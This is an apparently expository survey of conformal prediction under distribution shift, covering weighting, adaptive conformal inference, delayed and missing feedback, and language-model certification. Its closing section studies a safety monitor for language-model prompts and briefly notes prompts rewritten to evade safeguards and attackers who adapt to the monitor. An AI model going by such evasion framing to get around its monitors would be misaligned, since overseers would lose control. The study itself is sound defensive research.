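*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses the problem that arises when the weights are estimated from data that include the calibration inputs, as they usually are. The weights then depend on the same examples whose scores they adjust. The paper also shows that, even with known weights, the standard threshold is often more variable than it needs to be. A correction can remove the excess variability by using the fact that the true ratio averages 1 over the calibration distribution, but it gives up the finite-sample guarantee.

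Knowing the source of the shift can make the weights much easier to estimate. Suppose that 40% of patients are women at the first hospital and 60% at the second, but women have the same mix of measurements at both hospitals, and so do men. The weights are then 1.5 for women and 0.67 for men, however many measurements each record contains. Tibshirani and colleagues propose this approach for cases such as genetic data, where a shift in ancestry changes thousands of measurements at once.

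Weighting cannot help with kinds of patients that never appear in the calibration data. Very rare kinds can also reduce coverage, even when the weights are correct. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose 60% of the second hospital's patients are of a kind that is almost absent from the first, and the model predicts them very accurately. If one of them is in the calibration data, that patient's weight is so large that their tiny score sets the threshold. The intervals then miss nearly all of the other 40%, so coverage is about 60%.

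This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coverage on average over calibration samples. Most samples would contain no patient of this kind, and the method would then give every such patient an infinite interval. Capping large weights stops a single patient from setting the threshold, but it makes the weights wrong for rare kinds of patient.

### Shifts of an unknown form

If the relation between inputs and answers changes, the likelihood ratio of the inputs is the wrong correction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore ask how much coverage a method can lose under any kind of shift. The user fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for instance by giving recent patients more weight than older ones, and the new patient has weight 1. For independent examples, coverage is at least

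1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the share of example i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new example.

Suppose a hospital has 900 old records at a distance of 0.2 and 100 recent ones at a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, a 90% target guarantees only 54% coverage. Reducing the weight of the old records to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 85%, but the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 119. Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss of guaranteed coverage, but the interval would be the whole number line.

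The distances are unknown in practice, so the bound helps in choosing weights but doesn't guarantee a particular coverage rate. It can also be very pessimistic. A sharper version depends only on how the scores change, so a shift in measurements that the model ignores doesn't weaken the guarantee. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while the version that gave recent data more weight stayed close to it.

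Fixed weights also keep the full coverage guarantee when the data are exchangeable, whereas likelihood-ratio weights can lose it if they wrongly indicate a shift.

A few labelled patients from the second hospital allow a more specific correction. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, allow the risks to differ between hospitals but assume their order stays the same. If a smoker is more likely than a non-smoker to have a disease at the first hospital, the same must be true at the second. A model trained on the first hospital's records then still ranks patients correctly, and only the thresholds need to change. Wang and Qiao set one threshold per label, using weights that compare patients with that label at the two hospitals. Their coverage guarantee again depends on these weights being correct.

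### Calibrating without new labels

Sometimes the new data have no labels, and the relation between inputs and labels may have changed. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on the new inputs, using the model's own predictions as labels. They assume that each class stays as common as before and that its images change by a limited amount, as they might with a different camera. Guaranteed coverage is then 1 − α, minus a measure of the model's error on the old data, minus the size of the shift multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes in its input.

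The model's predictions are poor substitutes for labels because the predicted label always has the lowest score. The threshold is therefore too low, and each prediction set contains at most one label. To raise the threshold, Siahkali and colleagues replace the predicted label with a random one wherever the model is unsure. They use labelled old data to decide how unsure the model must be before its label is replaced.

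They tested this with an 80% target on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), all altered in appearance and overlaid with noise.

| Images and noise level | Calibrated on old data | Predicted labels | Predicted labels, random where unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% |
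| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0% | 26.4% | 86.1% |

Random labels helped in every row, but coverage on the noisiest digits was still far below the target. Where the method overshot the target, its sets were larger than necessary, averaging 24.6 labels on CIFAR-100 compared with 17.1 after calibration with the true new labels. A user without labels could not tell whether coverage was too low or too high.

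### Shifts that a model causes

A system that chooses its own data shifts the distribution of that data. If a model designs proteins and proposes those it predicts will work best, each round of proteins differs from the last. But the relation between a protein and its measured properties stays the same, and the system's designers know how it chose each candidate, so they can calculate the weights instead of estimating them.

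The calculation is harder than for an ordinary covariate shift because each choice depends on earlier results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) starts from a general formula in which an example's share is the total density of all orderings that put it last, divided by the total density of all orderings. This gives valid coverage for any joint density, but the user must know the density and sum over every ordering, and ten examples have 3,628,800 orderings.

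For systems that choose their own inputs, many of the terms cancel, and Prinster and colleagues derive a practical algorithm that handles several rounds of choices. Earlier work by Fannjiang and colleagues handled only one round. In simulated protein-design and active-learning tasks, the new algorithm maintained coverage where existing methods did not.

### Certifying both errors and answers

Likelihood ratios can also provide guarantees for selective classifiers. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) seek to certify that a system will answer at least a share β of new questions and get at most a share α of those answers wrong. Neither PQ learning nor a certificate for selective risk alone guarantees an answer rate on new data.

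Their method checks a fixed list of confidence thresholds. To estimate the answer rate, it counts how many unlabelled new questions pass the threshold. For the selective risk, it uses labelled old questions and the fact that the risk is at most α exactly when

E[w(X) · S(X) · (L − α)] ≤ 0

where the average is over the old distribution, S is 1 if the system answers and L is 1 if the answer is wrong. With α = 10%, a wrong answer adds 0.9 times its weight and a right one subtracts 0.1 times its weight. The method issues a certificate only if both conditions hold with a margin for sampling error, and otherwise it refuses.

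When the weights are unknown, Liu and colleagues divide the questions into groups in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each group. They estimate each group's weight by comparing its share of the new questions with its share of the old ones, and widen the margin to allow for errors in these estimates.

In 1,024 synthetic settings, the method issued certificates in 583 with true weights and in only 8 with estimated weights. The audit found no false certificates in either case. In one setting, full certification took 16,384 examples with true weights and 1,048,576 with estimated ones. This 64-fold difference somewhat overstates how much more data is needed when weights are estimated, because the two procedures also differed in other ways. Using more groups makes the assumption of constant weights more realistic but requires more data. With about a million examples, the method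 always certified with four groups but never with sixteen.

Some assumption about the weights is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid procedure can certify every setting that comfortably meets both requirements, however much data is available.

They also tried a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) to questions about news stories (NewsQA). The system had to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The method refused to approve either of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in all 1,000 runs for each. The researchers later used the correct answers to estimate that Llama could answer only about 5% of questions at that error rate and DeepSeek about 21%, so the refusals were justified. A simpler procedure without safety margins approved Llama in 99.9% of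 runs, although 27.8% of its answers were wrong.

### When the model changes but the questions do not

Likelihood-ratio weights cannot correct for a change in the model itself. If the questions are the same as before, every question has weight 1 and the threshold stays the same, even if the scores have changed.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how much this matters for eight small language models. They varied the numerical precision of the model's parameters, which affects memory use, and the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers. Operators often change these settings after calibration. Three levels of precision and four temperatures gave 12 configurations.

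For the main test, the models ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, average coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same configuration. It fell to an average of 63.9% over the other 11 configurations, and to 50.8% for each model's worst configuration. Coverage fell less on CommonsenseQA, an easier set, from 91.2% to an average of 82.7%. On a third data set, coverage fell by more than ten points for some models and rose above the target for others.

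For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer to a two-answer question a probability of 20% at a temperature of 1. This probability rises to 33% at a temperature of 2 and falls to 6% at 0.5. If the score is one minus the probability, the correct answer scores 0.67 at the higher temperature and 0.94 at the lower. A threshold of 0.75 set at the higher temperature would include the correct answer there but exclude it at the lower one.

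Pooling calibration data from all 12 configurations did not solve the problem, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was still only 68.6%. An operator who knows the final configuration can calibrate with it. Otherwise, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each configuration separately and using the largest threshold. This guarantees coverage for every calibrated configuration, but not for any others. It restored the target coverage in nearly all their tests, but made the prediction sets larger.

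## Adaptive conformal inference

Weighted methods need some knowledge of how the data have changed. If the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction, a conformal predictor can instead use its past misses to correct its prediction sets. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a one-line correction that reaches the target coverage in the long run on any sequence of data.

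### The update rule

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold from a fixed target miss rate α. Adaptive conformal inference replaces α with a working miss rate α_t, which changes after every prediction. Round t has three steps:

1. Build the prediction set from past scores, using α_t as the miss rate.
2. Observe the correct answer. Let err_t be 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not.
3. Update the working rate: α_t+1 = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

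With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of γ = 0.005, a hit adds 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 to the working rate, and a miss subtracts 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level when coverage is 90%. If more than 10% of predictions miss, the rate falls and the sets widen. The method returns every possible answer if the working rate is below 0, and the empty set if it is above 1.

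### Why the long-run rate holds

The proof uses no probability. Once the working rate drops below 0, the next set contains every answer, so it cannot miss and the rate rises. Each step is smaller than γ, so the rate can never fall below −γ. Similarly, it can never exceed 1 + γ, because an empty set always misses.

Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

α_T+1 = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses)

The left side stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the number of misses can't stray far from Tα. Dividing by γT gives the bound

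|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting working rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, the right side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 18,100 rounds, or about 72 years of daily stock-market predictions. The bound is this large mainly because it also covers the case of too few misses. The working rate can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting point, so the miss rate can exceed the target by at most 21/T, and 2,100 rounds are enough to guarantee a miss rate of no more than 11%.

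Within those rounds, the method can miss many times in a row. If it misses 22 times in a row from the start, the working rate is still 0.1%, and only the 23rd miss takes it below zero. The method then returns every answer for seven rounds, until the hits bring the rate back to zero. The run of misses can be longer after an easy period, when the working rate may be much higher than 10%. From 50%, for example, the method can miss 112 times in a row.

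A larger step shortens these runs and tightens the bound, but it also makes the sets fluctuate more:

| Step size | Possible misses in a row from the start | Rounds needed to guarantee a rate within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 18,100 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 4,600 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 1 | 109 |

Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the working rate fairly stable while still letting it adapt.

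### Tests on stocks, votes and chatbot replies

In their first experiment, they predicted stock volatility, defined as the square of a day's relative price change. Each day they refitted a standard financial model to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, and took the threshold from the scores over the same period. They compared this with a version that recalibrated the same way but kept the working rate at 10%. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days.

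For their main results, Gibbs and Candès picked four of twelve stocks because the fixed version clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed version failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage for the adaptive method varied no more than it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. The selection exaggerates how often the fixed version fails, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight stocks. The long-run bound does not explain this success, because over 500 days, starting from a working rate of 10%, it allows the miss rate to differ from its target by as much as 36 percentage points.

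The choice of score also affected coverage. Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the typical size of the errors changed with the market.

Gibbs and Candès's other experiment imitated the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to forecast county votes as results came in. They forecast Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties from demographic data and the previous election's results. To reproduce the night's drift, they ordered the counties by time zone, from Eastern to Hawaiian, and shuffled them within each zone. Forecasts began after the first 500 counties. Measured over windows of 300 counties, the fixed version's coverage fell sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive version's stayed close to 90%. The ordering leaves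 out another source of drift, the tendency of large urban counties to report later than small rural ones.

Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, used adaptive conformal inference to predict an upper bound on the number of tokens (word fragments) in a chatbot's next reply, so that a system could refuse requests that might exceed its budget. Besanson used token counts from logged conversations, calibrating on short conversations and testing on long ones. With a 90% target, the fixed threshold covered 98.8% of replies, so it was too cautious and would have blocked requests that fit the budget. The adaptive method, with a step size of 0.02, covered 90.0%.

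That figure is weak evidence that the limits were good, because average coverage would have been between 89.8% and 90.2% on any data. For this step size, the long-run bound on the gap between average coverage and the 90% target is 46/T, or 0.16 percentage points over the test's 29,314 replies.

### A trivial strategy with the same average

The useless method mentioned earlier also meets a long-run target of 90%, because it returns every answer 90% of the time and none otherwise. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to long-run average guarantees in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*.

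Adaptive conformal inference comes close to this strategy when its step size is large enough. At a step size of 10, a hit adds 1 to the working rate and a miss subtracts 9. If the working rate starts at 10%, every block of ten rounds has exactly one miss, and eight or nine of its sets contain every possible answer. This version is useless, yet it has the tightest bound in the table above, so the bound alone cannot justify the method.

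Gibbs and Candès offer a theorem about slow drift. Suppose that at any time there is an ideal working rate, which would make the probability of a miss exactly α. Let M_t be the actual probability of a miss in round t, and let Δ be the average change in the ideal rate from one round to the next. Then

E[(M_t − α)²] ≤ L(1 + γ)Δ/γ + Lγ/2

The constant L limits how fast the miss probability changes with the working rate. It equals 1 if the calibration scores match the current distribution. With L = 1, γ = 0.005 and a drift of 0.001 percentage points per round, the right side is 0.0045, so the typical (root-mean-square) gap is at most 6.7 points. Under the trivial strategy, the miss probability is always 0 or 1 and the typical gap is 30 points, so the theorem rules that strategy out when drift is slow. The guarantee is still loose for a 10% target, and it allows a gap of 5 points even with no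 drift.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The environment must follow a Markov chain, the whole process must be stationary, and the model and calibration scores must stay fixed. Gibbs and Candès refitted their models throughout both experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments.

Bastani and colleagues instead strengthen the long-run guarantee. In each round, their method, MVP, picks a threshold from a grid. It aims for 90% coverage separately for each threshold, counting only the rounds that use it. The trivial strategy fails this test because its full sets have 100% coverage and its empty sets have none. The guarantee also applies within groups that the user names in advance, such as women and patients over 65, and these groups may overlap. For a group and threshold that occur together in n rounds, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks roughly as 1/√n,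 even if an adversary chooses the data.

### Controlling error over short windows

The best step size in the slow-drift theorem is √(2Δ), but Δ is unknown in advance and may change. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) therefore run eight copies of the update in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and use a weighted average of their working rates. After each answer, copies that fitted it poorly lose weight. Every copy then receives a small equal share of the total weight, so one that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly when conditions change.

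For any window of n rounds, where the user chooses n in advance, the average squared gap between the working rate and the ideal rate is at most of the order of

√(log n / n) + √(V / n)

where V is the total movement of the ideal rate within the window. This result allows the model to be refitted and does not need the random-state assumption. It still requires a score distribution without gaps, and turning it into a statement about coverage also requires one without sharp spikes.

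In a simulation, the data jumped back and forth by small amounts, then by large amounts, then by small amounts again. The eight-copy method adjusted its step size each time. AgACI, a 2022 method by Zaffran and colleagues that gives old and recent performance similar weight, increased its step size slowly and never reduced it. MVP did not follow the jumps. When the data did not change, AgACI and MVP did slightly better than the eight-copy method.

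The eight-copy method loses its exact long-run guarantee because it adapts faster. Gibbs and Candès report that its average miss rate can differ slightly from the target in the long run, although the difference was negligible in every example they examined. Making the weights respond more and more slowly restores the exact rate, but the method then reacts less to new shifts.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) presents a related method that starts a new copy of its underlying algorithm in every round. According to the pseudocode in the software paper *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), each copy runs for a limited time, and the method weights the active copies by their performance. There is therefore always a recent copy that is little affected by data from before a shift.

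### When answers arrive late

These updates assume that each outcome is known before the next prediction. A hospital that predicts 30-day survival for ten patients a day makes 300 predictions while it waits 30 days for an outcome.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version in which each answer updates the working rate used τ rounds later. With a delay of five, the answer from round 1 sets the rate for round 6, which in turn sets the rate for round 11. Rounds 2, 7 and 12 form a separate chain. Each of the τ chains has its own working rate and only 1/τ of the data, so the long-run bound becomes τ times larger. For the hospital, the bound is 54,300/T. Bringing it down to one percentage point would take 5.43 million predictions, or nearly 1,500 years.

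Much of this penalty comes from splitting the data into chains. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) analyses a single working rate that changes whenever an answer arrives, up to D rounds late. The delay then multiplies only how far the rate can overshoot 0 or 1, because up to D misses may still be unreported when the rate crosses zero. For a single stream with a delay of 300 and a step size of 0.005, the same argument limits the gap to 290/T after T answers, so 29,000 answers are enough to bring it down to 0.01. However, the working rate could fall as low as −1.35. It would then take 2,700 hits to climb back to zero, and the method would return every possible answer until it did.

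In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, delay did no harm when the model's errors were independent and their distribution did not change. After a sudden shift, longer delays generally led to deeper drops in coverage. When each error was correlated with the one before, performance depended mainly on how the delay compared with the errors' "memory", the number of rounds over which their correlation falls to about 37%. Once the delay was longer than the memory, the best step size was close to the smallest they tried, because old errors were then of little use for predicting new ones.

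### When answers never arrive

A safety monitor that approves a prompt to a language model may never receive feedback on whether that decision was right. Some work from 2025 allows for missing feedback. Wang and colleagues assume that the correct answer arrives only some of the time, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani assume that it arrives only when the prediction set contains it.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that the system never learns the correct label when it makes a prediction. In each round, the system either returns a prediction set or asks for the correct label, for example by passing a prompt to a human reviewer. It asks at random, in a fraction 1/∛T of the T rounds. It uses each label to work out how every candidate threshold would have performed in that round, then favours thresholds that would have covered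 the label with small sets.

For k candidate thresholds and a chosen level β, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln k) + 1) / ∛T

Every label request counts as a miss in this figure. With 32 thresholds and a million rounds, the system requests labels in 1% of rounds and guarantees coverage within 4.7 points of β.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5% on new ordinary prompts and 59.1% on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. For a stream that short, the guaranteed coverage is 25 percentage points below β, but the measured coverage was higher. They also ran adaptive conformal inference, giving it the correct label after every prediction. It produced smaller sets at similar coverage, though Skalse and colleagues found the difference surprisingly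 small given that their method received only about 5% of the labels.

The guarantee assumes the whole sequence of prompts is fixed in advance. It covers an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but not one who changes the next prompt in response to the monitor's last decision.
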